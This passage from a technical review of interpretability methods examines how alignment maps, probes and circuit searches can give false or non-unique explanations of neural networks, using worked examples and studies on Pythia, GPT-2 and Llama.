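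### Language models that can't do the task

The second main task, indirect object identification, uses sentences such as "Ann and Ben were at the market. Ben gave the basket to", where the next word should be "Ann". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABBA, as here, or ABAB, as when the second sentence begins "Ann gave the basket to". Changing this variable should change the predicted name.

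Sutter and colleagues used four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger ones learned the task. With RevNets on the middle layer, all four aligned perfectly with the algorithm when their weights were random. The two small models also aligned after full training, although less accurately than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the models' activations may point in similar directions late in training, which would make the necessary information harder for the map to extract.

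In the 410-million model, the size of the map needed fell as training went on:

- An eight-layer RevNet was nearly perfect at every stage, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000.
- A four-layer RevNet did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. At that stage the model may have been predicting common words and mostly ignoring the context.
- RevNets with one or two layers became perfect later in training.
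- Rotations came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed its accuracy on the task.

One natural interpretation is that the map has to do whatever part of the task the model can't yet do, so researchers should prefer the simplest map that fits. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing and say their results incline them towards linear representation, but they could not justify the intuition formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

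There is also no agreed way to trade accuracy against simplicity, and which algorithm looks better can depend on how simplicity is measured. In ordinary networks trained on the three-pair task, rotations fitted the and-or algorithm better than the and-or-and algorithm. But one-layer RevNets only 4 wide were nearly perfect for and-or-and, while one-layer RevNets of any width fell short of perfect for and-or in the networks' second layer.

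A failed search is also hard to interpret. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on 410-million-parameter models from five other seeds, one model learned the task, but they found no map that aligned it with the algorithm. They suspect the map's training was at fault. On the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the map's error stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000, then suddenly dropped. The run lasted about 7,800 steps, so stopping slightly earlier would have produced a false negative.

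### New sentences and new names

No sentence appeared in both the training and test sets, so the maps for untrained models had not simply memorised sentences. But because the same names appeared in both sets, Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the 410-million-parameter model with different names for training and testing the map.

Even complex maps now failed when the network had random weights. With the fully trained model, the RevNet still scored perfectly and the rotation fairly high.

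The map for the untrained model had probably learned how that model's random weights encoded each name, and which activations would make the model produce that name. This worked for new sentences about names in the map's training data, but not for new names. The trained model seems to handle the pattern in much the same way for all names, so a map learned from some names also works for others.

Unlike the ordinary test, the stricter test therefore distinguishes a model that can do the task from one that can't. But Sutter and colleagues tried only the ABAB/ABBA algorithm on this task, so other algorithms might also pass.

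### The same problem with probes

Researchers had already met this problem with probes, which are small models trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. A probe can recover information that the network never uses, and interventions were supposed to fix this by testing the activations' causal effects. But a powerful probe has a second weakness, which flexible alignment maps share. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Its accuracy may then reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network represents.

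Their remedy is a control task. To test a probe for parts of speech, they gave every distinct word a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. The random tags have no linguistic pattern, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on the language model ELMo | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
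|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural probe is hardly more accurate than the linear one on the real task but is far better at memorising. Measuring selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

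A control task doesn't fully isolate the probe's contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights, so that accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Researchers also have to design the control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so one of the paper's controls gives all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from information about position.

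### Controls for causal methods

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, adapted control tasks to interventions. In a task where swapping a direction should change a model's next word from "he" to "she", the control replaces these words with "dog" and "give". They compared single-direction DAS with methods that don't use the model's output to choose a direction. On the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, DAS had by far the largest average effect, at 9.95 on a log-odds scale, compared with 3.42 for linear probes. After they subtracted the effect on the control task, DAS scored 2.48 and the probes 3.79. Much of DAS's advantage came from its ability to make the model produce whatever output the researcher chose.

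This control is less demanding than random tags in one respect, because it keeps the original grouping of the inputs. A method can still use a real distinction between masculine and feminine subjects and connect it to an arbitrary pair of words. This test mainly measures how easily the method can control the output.

An untrained network is a more direct control, because it hasn't learned any algorithm for the task. Arora and colleagues found that DAS had some causal effect even at initialisation. Wu and colleagues had earlier tried their version of DAS on LLaMA-7B with random weights, using the task of saying whether a price lay within a given range. The IIA varied from 0 to 69 per cent depending on which word's activation they changed. Always giving the most common answer would score 66 per cent. Where the IIA was near that level, the learned subspace made the model say "yes" or "no" but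 didn't make it choose correctly between them.

The scores from the untrained model fell to zero when Wu and colleagues changed the instructions or added irrelevant text. On Alpaca, a trained model based on LLaMA, the best alignments kept an IIA of at least 0.83 under such changes. The scores also fell to zero on a second untrained model with a different seed, but that result is less informative because a rotation learned on one trained model might not fit another either.

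The best alignment still reached an IIA of 0.71 on prices that Alpaca had classified wrongly. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model used the right mechanism but narrowly missed the right answer. Given what Sutter and colleagues later found, the rotation may instead have supplied part of the answer.

Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, argue that DAS is too flexible, because it finds structure in untrained models, and also not flexible enough, because it misses nonlinear structure. Their alternative uses no alignment map. They briefly train a language model on one altered example, such as "tall" in place of "taller", and measure which other examples change with it. In trained models, the change spread mainly to words that use "-er" in the same way, so altering "taller" affected other comparatives more than it affected nouns such as "teacher". The method's score for separating the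 two uses was 0.74 to 0.89 in five trained models and 0.51 to 0.54 in untrained versions of them, where 0.5 is chance. The method therefore passes the untrained-model control, but it can't choose between rival feature decompositions because it groups examples and doesn't divide the activation space into variables.

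## Linear maps that join unrelated directions

Restricting alignment maps to linear ones rules out lookup tables such as the one for the "and" network, but some false fits remain possible. If one direction separates the inputs and another controls the output, a linear map can join them into a single coordinate, even if the network never connects the two directions. That coordinate can pass an interchange intervention test.

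### A swap along the diagonal

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a simple case. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 for some inputs and −1 for the others, but the later layers don't use it, so its axis is a null direction. The second is 0 for every input, but any other value would change the output. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction dormant. Swapping the value of either unit alone between two runs doesn't change the output, because the later layers don't use the first unit and the second has the same value in both runs.

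A swap along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 does have an effect. If the base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0), their coordinates along the diagonal are −1/√2 and 1/√2. The swap therefore moves the base by √2 along the diagonal, which adds 1 to each unit and gives (0, 1). Exchanging the base and source gives (0, −1). The dormant unit's value now depends on the source, so the diagonal appears to carry the feature that distinguishes the inputs.

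A network with three hidden units allows a comparison with an ordinary pathway. It maps the input x to the activations (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Below, the base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 5.

| What the experimenter swaps | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The diagonal (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
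| The diagonal (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

For any pair of inputs, swapping either h₃ or the first diagonal produces the source's output. But swapping the whole plane of h₁ and h₂ has no effect, because the first diagonal adds 4 to the output and the other subtracts 4.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 Small as it completes sentences such as "Ben gave the basket to" with the other person's name. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send the order of the names to heads in layers 9 to 11, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. This MLP has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions among its hidden units are null.

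They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction in these hidden units and another in the residual stream just after the layer. Each swap was meant to make the model choose the wrong name. They measured the percentage by which each swap reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. A value above 100 per cent means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

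| What they swapped | Gap closed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP's hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its null part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

No direction in the residual stream is null for every later component, so for this comparison "null" directions are those that have no effect on the three main heads that copy the name. Removing the null part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but little of the residual stream direction's. Swapping all the MLP's hidden units slightly strengthened the right answer.

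Makelov and colleagues also trained DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the effect of each swap to the real MLP's output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect. This is their best evidence that the direction depends on the MLP's position in the network and not on anything the MLP learned. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. The hidden units of such an MLP also receive the signal, so they will separate the inputs. Some combination of these units can usually push the residual stream in the direction that the later component uses.

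The same mechanism may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing layers that don't seem to store it. For example, they can make a model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by changing the weights of one MLP. Makelov and colleagues found that, in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, one popular editing method is nearly equivalent to intervening along a single direction. Without the null part of that direction, the intervention had almost no effect. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the layer stores the fact.

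### Are null directions a sign of an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The activations that real inputs produce fill only part of the space, and nothing forces that part to be orthogonal to the null directions. A direction that describes how the activations vary will therefore usually have a component in the null directions, even if the network uses it.

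In the three-unit network, the direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues regard as the faithful one. Removing its null part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues swap with only this remainder, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ keeps 20 per cent of its effect. By the same calculation, the diagonal, which is the supposed illusion, keeps 40 per cent, more than h₃ does.

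These percentages depend on whether the remainder, which is shorter than 1, is rescaled. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before swapping. In this network, rescaling removes the loss completely, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the loss larger. Only one direction, (0, 2, 1), is perpendicular to all the null directions, so h₃ and the diagonal have the same rescaled remainder, and swapping along it gives an output of 5. With or without rescaling, the test can't identify the diagonal as the false pathway.

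Both papers also note that rotating the hidden layer can exchange the roles of the directions. With a suitable rotation, the diagonal becomes the axis that transmits the signal, and the other two axes are a null direction and a dormant one. Wu and colleagues describe the network as computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways, and conclude that it has more than one correct abstraction. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between the directions is artificial in this example. They reply that the corresponding rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix an MLP's hidden units with the residual stream, and that there is good evidence that different components do different jobs. They also admit that it is hard to define the true explanation against which something counts as an illusion.

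Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed only 4.2 per cent of the answers, which they would count as a failure to find anything. The logit gap can also be misleading. If the probabilities of the right and wrong names move from 50.5 and 49.5 per cent to 50.25 and 49.75, the gap shrinks by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components usually contribute to a signal, so closing nearly half the gap is a large effect for one component.

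Neither side thinks that the model normally gets the order of the names from this MLP, so they disagree less about it than the word "illusion" suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. They are right that a null part doesn't disqualify a direction. But the result with random weights shows that DAS can find an effect in a component that has learned nothing.

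### Joining gender to verb number

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues extend the problem to directions that the network normally uses. They imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, and add a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't affect the model's behavior. But an alignment map can join it to the direction that controls the verb's number. Copying the joined coordinate's value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then makes the model continue with "are" instead of "is". They call a coordinate that joins two causally unrelated directions a parasite feature.

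Real models often have directions that separate inputs by gender, so the extra neuron isn't necessary. These directions needn't be null either, since the model may use gender for other purposes, such as choosing between "he" and "she". Sutter and colleagues regard the illusion described by Makelov and colleagues as a special case.

Two coordinates are enough to show how the map works. Let g be the subject's gender, −1 or 1, and let n be its number, −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The verb is plural if n is above zero. "The man" is (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1). Replacing the component of "the man" along the diagonal (1, 1) with that of "the woman" moves "the man" to (0, 0), which is on the boundary, so the verb is not yet plural.

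An invertible linear map can move it further. Let the new coordinates be

y₁ = g

y₂ = n − g

"The man" becomes (−1, 0) and "the woman" becomes (1, −2). Replacing the man's y₁ with the woman's gives (1, 0). Converting back gives g = 1 and n = y₂ + y₁ = 1, so the verb is now plural.

The swapped coordinate is still just gender, but it now controls the verb because the map changed what the swap holds fixed from n to n − g. If gender rises while n − g stays the same, number has to rise too. This is the same ambiguity as in the four-state example, where the effect of changing x₁ depended on which other variable stayed fixed.

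### Conditions for a false linear fit

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map of this kind exists under three conditions:

1. Some direction steers the output. Activations beyond a threshold on one side always give one answer, and those beyond the same threshold on the other side give the other.
2. Some direction separates the inputs into two classes, with a margin on each side of zero.
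3. The two directions are not parallel, and the classes are far enough apart compared with the spread inside each class.

The last condition ensures that one map can handle both kinds of swap. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, and the map converts each unit of difference along the separating direction into λ units of movement along the steering direction. Then λ must be large enough that a swap between classes moves the activation past the threshold, but small enough that a swap within a class does not.

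For example, suppose the classes are at least 2 apart and each has a spread of at most 0.2. Suppose also that activations along the steering direction normally lie between −1.5 and −1, and that the thresholds are at −0.5 and 0.5. Moving an activation from −1.5 past 0.5 takes a shift of more than 2, so λ must be above 1. A swap within a class must shift an activation at −1 by less than 0.5, so λ must be below 2.5. Any value between 1 and 2.5 works.

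The proof shows that swaps within a class leave the output unchanged. The unchanged output matches the algorithm's only if the network already gives the algorithm's answers. The network does so in the addition task below, but not in the gender example, where the algorithm gives "the woman" a plural verb and the network gives it a singular one.

A rotation has less freedom, because it measures the difference and moves the activation along the same direction. If the separating and steering directions are perpendicular, a difference of 2 between the classes can produce a movement of at most 1 along the steering direction. The theorem for rotations therefore requires classes that are far apart in absolute terms and that each have limited spread along both directions. (The printed proof subtracts the steering direction from the separating one, which pushes the output the wrong way, but the argument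 works if it adds them.) In the example above, if gender were −3 or 3 instead of −1 or 1, a swap along the diagonal would move "the man" from (−3, −1) to (0, 2), which gives a plural verb.

### Parasites in trained language models

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasite features in real models using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the activation and then applies an invertible linear transformation to two of the resulting coordinates. The experimenter then swaps one of these two coordinates.

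The first test used Pythia-1b and sentences with singular subjects, such as "The woman next to the counter". The goal was for masculine subjects to produce singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones. The learned maps made gender control the verb on new sentences, most strongly in layer 4. Rotations also had some effect, but less consistently. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best flexible map made the intended kind of verb about 17 times as likely relative to the other kind, compared with about 8 times for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the figure was about 12 times for both rotations and the more flexible maps.

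The second test used a more plausible algorithm, one that researchers had taken seriously. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes two-digit addition as one of its tasks. The proposed algorithm adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately, and a carry variable records whether the ones digits add up to more than 9. For example, 27 + 64 has a carry and 18 + 11 does not. Replacing the carry in the first sum with the one from the second should change the first answer from 91 to 81.

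Llama-3.1-8b gets more than 99 per cent of such sums right, but earlier searches with rotations had failed to find the carry. Searches with slightly more flexible maps found it, most clearly in layer 20. A researcher might well conclude that Llama stores the carry in a way that rotations miss.

But the method also worked for changes that make no arithmetic sense. Sutter and colleagues trained nine maps, each making the carry change the answer by a different number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. With a change of 3, for example, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should give 88. Every map succeeded in at least 96.6 per cent of cases. Llama surely doesn't have a separate mechanism for each of these rules, so success with 10 is not evidence that it has a mechanism for the usual rule.

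Testing a map on new inputs doesn't reveal that it joins unrelated directions. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences such as "The movie was excellent and pleasant" to make the topic, entertainment or food, control whether Llama called the sentiment positive or negative. On sentences with entirely new nouns and adjectives, swaps between topics still made the intended label about 37 times as likely relative to the other. The fit carries over because both directions are real regularities of the model that also hold for new words. In the earlier RevNet experiment, by contrast, the maps for untrained models failed on new names.

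### Sufficient but not necessary

A successful swap shows that changing a coordinate is sufficient to change the output, but not that the network needs the coordinate. Sutter and colleagues tested whether Llama needs the carry coordinate by removing the plane that contains it and having the model add as usual.

| What they removed in layer 20 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
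| The plane with the carry coordinate | 98.8% |
| Random planes, average of ten | 99.12% |

Llama evidently doesn't depend much on this plane. However, language models can compensate for a removed component, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model normally ignores the plane. Removing a real carry variable could give the same result if Llama also stored it elsewhere. The experiment also doesn't measure, for comparison, how much accuracy falls after removing a plane that carries a feature the model is known to use. It couldn't include the gender task, because the model doesn't follow that task's rule.

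Sutter and colleagues also plotted the plane by moving randomly chosen prompts to points all over it and colouring each point by how the output changed. In the plot for the carry, prompts with and without a carry formed two separate clusters along one diagonal. The answer rose by 10 on one side of the other diagonal and fell by 10 on the opposite side. Both clusters lay in the region between, where the answer didn't change. The plot for gender and verb number had the same structure.

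They also made the plot for the subject's number, which the model does use and which controls the verb's number. Here each cluster lay inside the region for its own answer, and one direction could both separate the inputs and steer the output.

The regions the clusters lie in support this diagnosis more reliably than the right angle between the diagonals does. The plot uses the learned coordinates, and stretching them changes the angle but not which region each cluster lies in. If both clusters lie where the answer doesn't change, moving a prompt from one cluster to the other has no effect, although swapping one coordinate does. The three-unit network behaves the same way, since swapping h₁ and h₂ together cancels the effect of the diagonal.

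Swapping the whole plane is therefore a useful check, and its result doesn't depend on the axes chosen inside the plane. The check isn't decisive, because a plane could contain two genuine features with opposite effects. Makelov and colleagues think near-perfect cancellation is unlikely to be common, though they note that researchers have found whole attention heads that partly cancel each other.

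### Activations the network does not normally produce

The diagonal swap in the three-unit network sets h₂ to 2, although h₂ is 0 for every input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such departures from a network's normal activations "divergence" and study them in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*.

Even ordinary swaps can produce activations outside the normal distribution. Suppose the normal activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that trying every combination of coordinates will eventually produce a point outside the normal region, unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also found that three kinds of intervention moved language models' activations away from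 their normal distribution: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapping subspaces found by a version of DAS.

Divergence can be harmless, most simply when it occurs only along null directions. It can also be harmless when the output depends only on a coordinate's sign and the intervention gives that coordinate an unusual value with the right sign.

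The harmful kind uses a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs of the relevant kind. Grant and colleagues give an example with four numbers, a, b, c and d, that feed into three ReLU units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(b − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network answers "A" if the sum of the units is above zero. The experimenter tries to turn B inputs into A inputs by adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

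| Activation (a, b, c, d) | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, after the addition | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, after the addition | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The answer changes to "A" in both cases, so the output alone doesn't distinguish them. In the first case, the intervention activates only u₃, which no real input activates. In the second, it activates u₁, which some real A inputs also activate.

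Divergence can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, "C", and an extra number for the context. When this number is low, the intervention makes the network answer "A", as intended. At 0.9 it makes the network answer "C", which the network would not do at that value without the intervention. An experimenter who tested only low values would miss this, and testing every context is impractical.

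Whether a departure is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to claim. For example, activating u₃ doesn't matter to the claim that adding this vector makes the network answer "A", but it undermines the claim that the network normally recognises A inputs in this way. Grant and colleagues say they have no general method for identifying harmful departures. As a partial remedy, they add a term to the training of DAS that keeps the new activations close to normal ones with the same values of the algorithm's variables. In a language model, giving this term a small weight reduced the divergence without lowering the IIA. In a synthetic task, the divergence on their measure was 0.032 for alignments trained only on the network's outputs and 0.007 for alignments trained only on a version of the new term. Both kinds had an IIA above 99 per cent, but the second transferred better to new classes.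 They stress that smaller departures can still activate hidden pathways.

Parasite features show that the result of a check for divergence depends on the inputs used for comparison. In the example with gender and number, the swap turned "the man" into (1, 1), which is the activation the network normally produces for "the women". This activation is unusual only in comparison with singular feminine subjects, which are the inputs the swap is supposed to imitate.

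### Can "causally unrelated" be defined?

By definition, the two directions joined in a parasite feature must be causally independent, a term that Sutter and colleagues acknowledge they use informally. They suggest two conditions, either of which they think should usually be enough for independence. The first is that the directions concern unrelated concepts, such as gender and verb number, which a competent model should process separately. The second is that moving along the separating direction doesn't affect how the steering direction controls the output.

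The condition about concepts relies on knowledge of the task, but a model might connect things that its task keeps apart. For instance, a model might make sentiment depend on topic if its training data contained more complaints about food than about films. The condition also doesn't help with addition, where the carry and the tens digit are related.

In the condition about movement, "moving along the separating direction" is ambiguous because a gender classifier measures g without specifying how to change it. Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises g by 1, and so does adding (1, 1), but only (1, 1) also raises n. Gender has no effect on the verb if we hold n fixed while changing g, but it does if we hold n − g fixed, because n then changes with g. So we can't call gender and verb number causally unrelated without first deciding which variable to hold fixed, and that decision is part of the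 decomposition we were trying to find.

Rotations settle this by convention, because they hold everything perpendicular to the chosen direction fixed. But rescaling the units can change which directions are perpendicular without changing what the network computes.

The network's own activations offer a less arbitrary answer. The activations for "the man" and "the woman" differ by (2, 0), and adding this difference to the activation for "the man" leaves the verb singular. This method doesn't require dividing the layer into features first, but it does require pairs of inputs that differ only in the property being studied. Such pairs are easy to find for gender but not for carries. Two sums that differ in their carry also differ in at least one digit, so the difference between their activations may mix the carry with those digits.

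The control with arbitrary numbers avoids the problem because it doesn't require a definition of causal independence. If a search can make the carry change the answer by 3 or 7 as easily as by 10, its success with 10 is little evidence of how Llama adds. Even then, Llama might still store a carry variable nonlinearly, as Sutter and colleagues note.

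## Several algorithms and locations with perfect causal scores

Rotations, reversible networks and linear maps that join unrelated directions all change a layer's coordinates. A researcher could rule out these changes by requiring each variable of an algorithm to correspond to particular neurons. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, imposed this restriction on networks small enough to check exhaustively and still found many explanations with perfect scores.

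### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes the exclusive or (xor) of two inputs and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation of this network consists of an algorithm, in this case a combination of logic gates, and a place in the network for each gate. Some researchers find the place first and then work out the algorithm, while others start from an algorithm and look for its place. The paper tests both approaches.

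For the place-first approach, they listed every circuit, meaning every selection of neurons and connections that includes a path from input to output. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and called it perfect if it still gave every right answer. They then looked for logic gates that fit the neurons of each perfect circuit, working from the input towards the output. For each neuron, they tried the possible cutoffs, counting activations above the cutoff as 1 and those below it as 0, and recorded which gates would produce these values. Each consistent choice of gates for a whole circuit is an interpretation.

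The algorithm-first approach started from the 56 formulas for xor that use "and", "or" and "not" and have at most three levels. It assigned each formula's intermediate gates to every possible group of neurons and measured the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of each assignment, or mapping. The perfect mappings that remained after redundant ones were removed were called minimal.

The example network had 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The algorithm-first search of this network tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each algorithm. Therefore, even with the coordinates fixed, an IIA of 100 per cent did not single out one algorithm or one location for it.

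They repeated the searches on many networks trained to compute a single gate. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. These medians exclude networks for which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation. The network with 159 mappings had unusually many, since networks with three neurons per layer averaged about ten, although that average includes gates simpler than xor.

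Incomplete training explains little of this variety, since training to a much lower error reduced the number of matching algorithms only modestly. Teaching a network several gates at once had a clearer effect. Both counts fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, but the changes beyond four were not statistically significant. A network that learns more tasks presumably has less spare capacity, so the counts may not keep growing with width in a language model, which has many tasks to learn.

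Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It had two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and a single output. They could not enumerate the circuits of the whole network, but they found 3,209 perfect circuits in the small part at the end. Each of these forms a perfect circuit for the whole classifier when joined to the complete first part, so the classifier has at least 3,209.

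### The same mechanism described twice

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour with the same strategy but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places in the network. This definition is broad, so moving a gate to a neighbouring neuron or adding a connection that doesn't change the answers is enough to make an explanation incompatible with the original.

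A second xor network, which they describe in detail, shows how much duplication this allows. Four of the 56 formulas had perfect mappings, twelve in all. The two simplest formulas are:

(x₁ or x₂) and not (x₁ and x₂)

not ((x₁ and x₂) or not (x₁ or x₂))

These differ only in which intermediate values they negate. The other two formulas are also negated versions of each other, and they add only a second, unnecessary check of "x₁ or x₂". If we ignore negations, six mappings remain, and they largely agree about the first hidden layer. Neuron 2 carries "x₁ and x₂", while neurons 1 and 3 both appear as locations for "x₁ or x₂".

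The perfect scores are inconsistent with neurons 1 and 3 being two copies of the same variable. The table shows two interventions and the input each neuron takes its value from.

| Place of "or" | What the experimenter swaps | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | "or", from (0, 0) into (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | "or" and "and", from (0, 1) into (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

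Both interventions produce the same activations and therefore the same output, but the two mappings predict different outputs. The mapping that puts "or" in neuron 1 has a perfect score, so the output must be 0, and the mapping that puts "or" in neuron 3 fails. The same argument with the two neurons' roles exchanged shows that the other mapping fails too.

IIA doesn't detect either failure because the paper's version changes one variable at a time, while full causal abstraction also covers changes to several variables at once. Assigning "or" to neurons 1 and 3 together would pass this test, since the swap would replace the whole layer. Some of the non-uniqueness therefore comes from testing too few interventions.

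The counts of interpretations contain even more duplication. One circuit in this network has 24 interpretations, half of which say a certain neuron computes "not both" and half "neither". Both readings fit because the neuron's activation has three levels, for zero, one or two true inputs, and the cutoff can go in either gap. Other interpretations use the same cutoffs and differ only in how their gates treat a combination of values that no input produces. An intervention could produce such a combination, but this search used only ordinary runs. The hundreds of thousands of interpretations are therefore weaker evidence about causal tests than the much smaller number of mappings.

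In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the negated formulas are equivalent, as long as exchanging 0 and 1 is allowed. Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by comparing the activations of many implementations. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and produced 100 transformers for each. Four algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. The average similarity score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so equivalence may be a matter of degree. However, the method compares separate networks and doesn't choose between two algorithms that both fit the same network.

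### Many circuits and one mechanism

A broader reply is that discovery methods extract different circuits from a single mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of random words, for example by answering D after "A B C D … A B C". The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of them. The researchers extracted three circuits for each model in each of the five conditions, 75 in total, by removing connections that had little effect on the output.

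Circuits from different bands shared 37 to 76 per cent of their combined connections, depending on the model. Repeated extractions from the same band shared only slightly more, 39 to 80 per cent, so the differences between bands are little evidence of specialisation. The connections that appeared in only one condition also were not specialised. Adding them to the connections common to all conditions raised accuracy on the other conditions by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own condition. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions did nearly as well as the full circuits.

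To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first word. The transformers had to either copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these transformers, direct ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the two rules shared only 21 per cent of their connections, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

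They also swapped activations between frequency bands, with an IIA of at least 0.94 in all but the smallest model. This is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism because each swap replaced the whole residual stream at the last word in a late layer, such as layer 23 of 24. By then the model may already have computed most of the answer, so different earlier steps could still give the same result.

The study supports the view that different circuits can belong to one mechanism, and Makou and colleagues warn against treating any single circuit as *the* mechanism. They don't claim that all differences between circuits are superficial. Their experiments didn't compare rival algorithms for the copying task, so several algorithms might still match one network.

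Other experiments suggest larger differences. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that identify the indirect object, and penalised the search for reusing connections. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared only 96, yet each was right every time when the rest of the network contributed nothing. Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active when the network runs normally.

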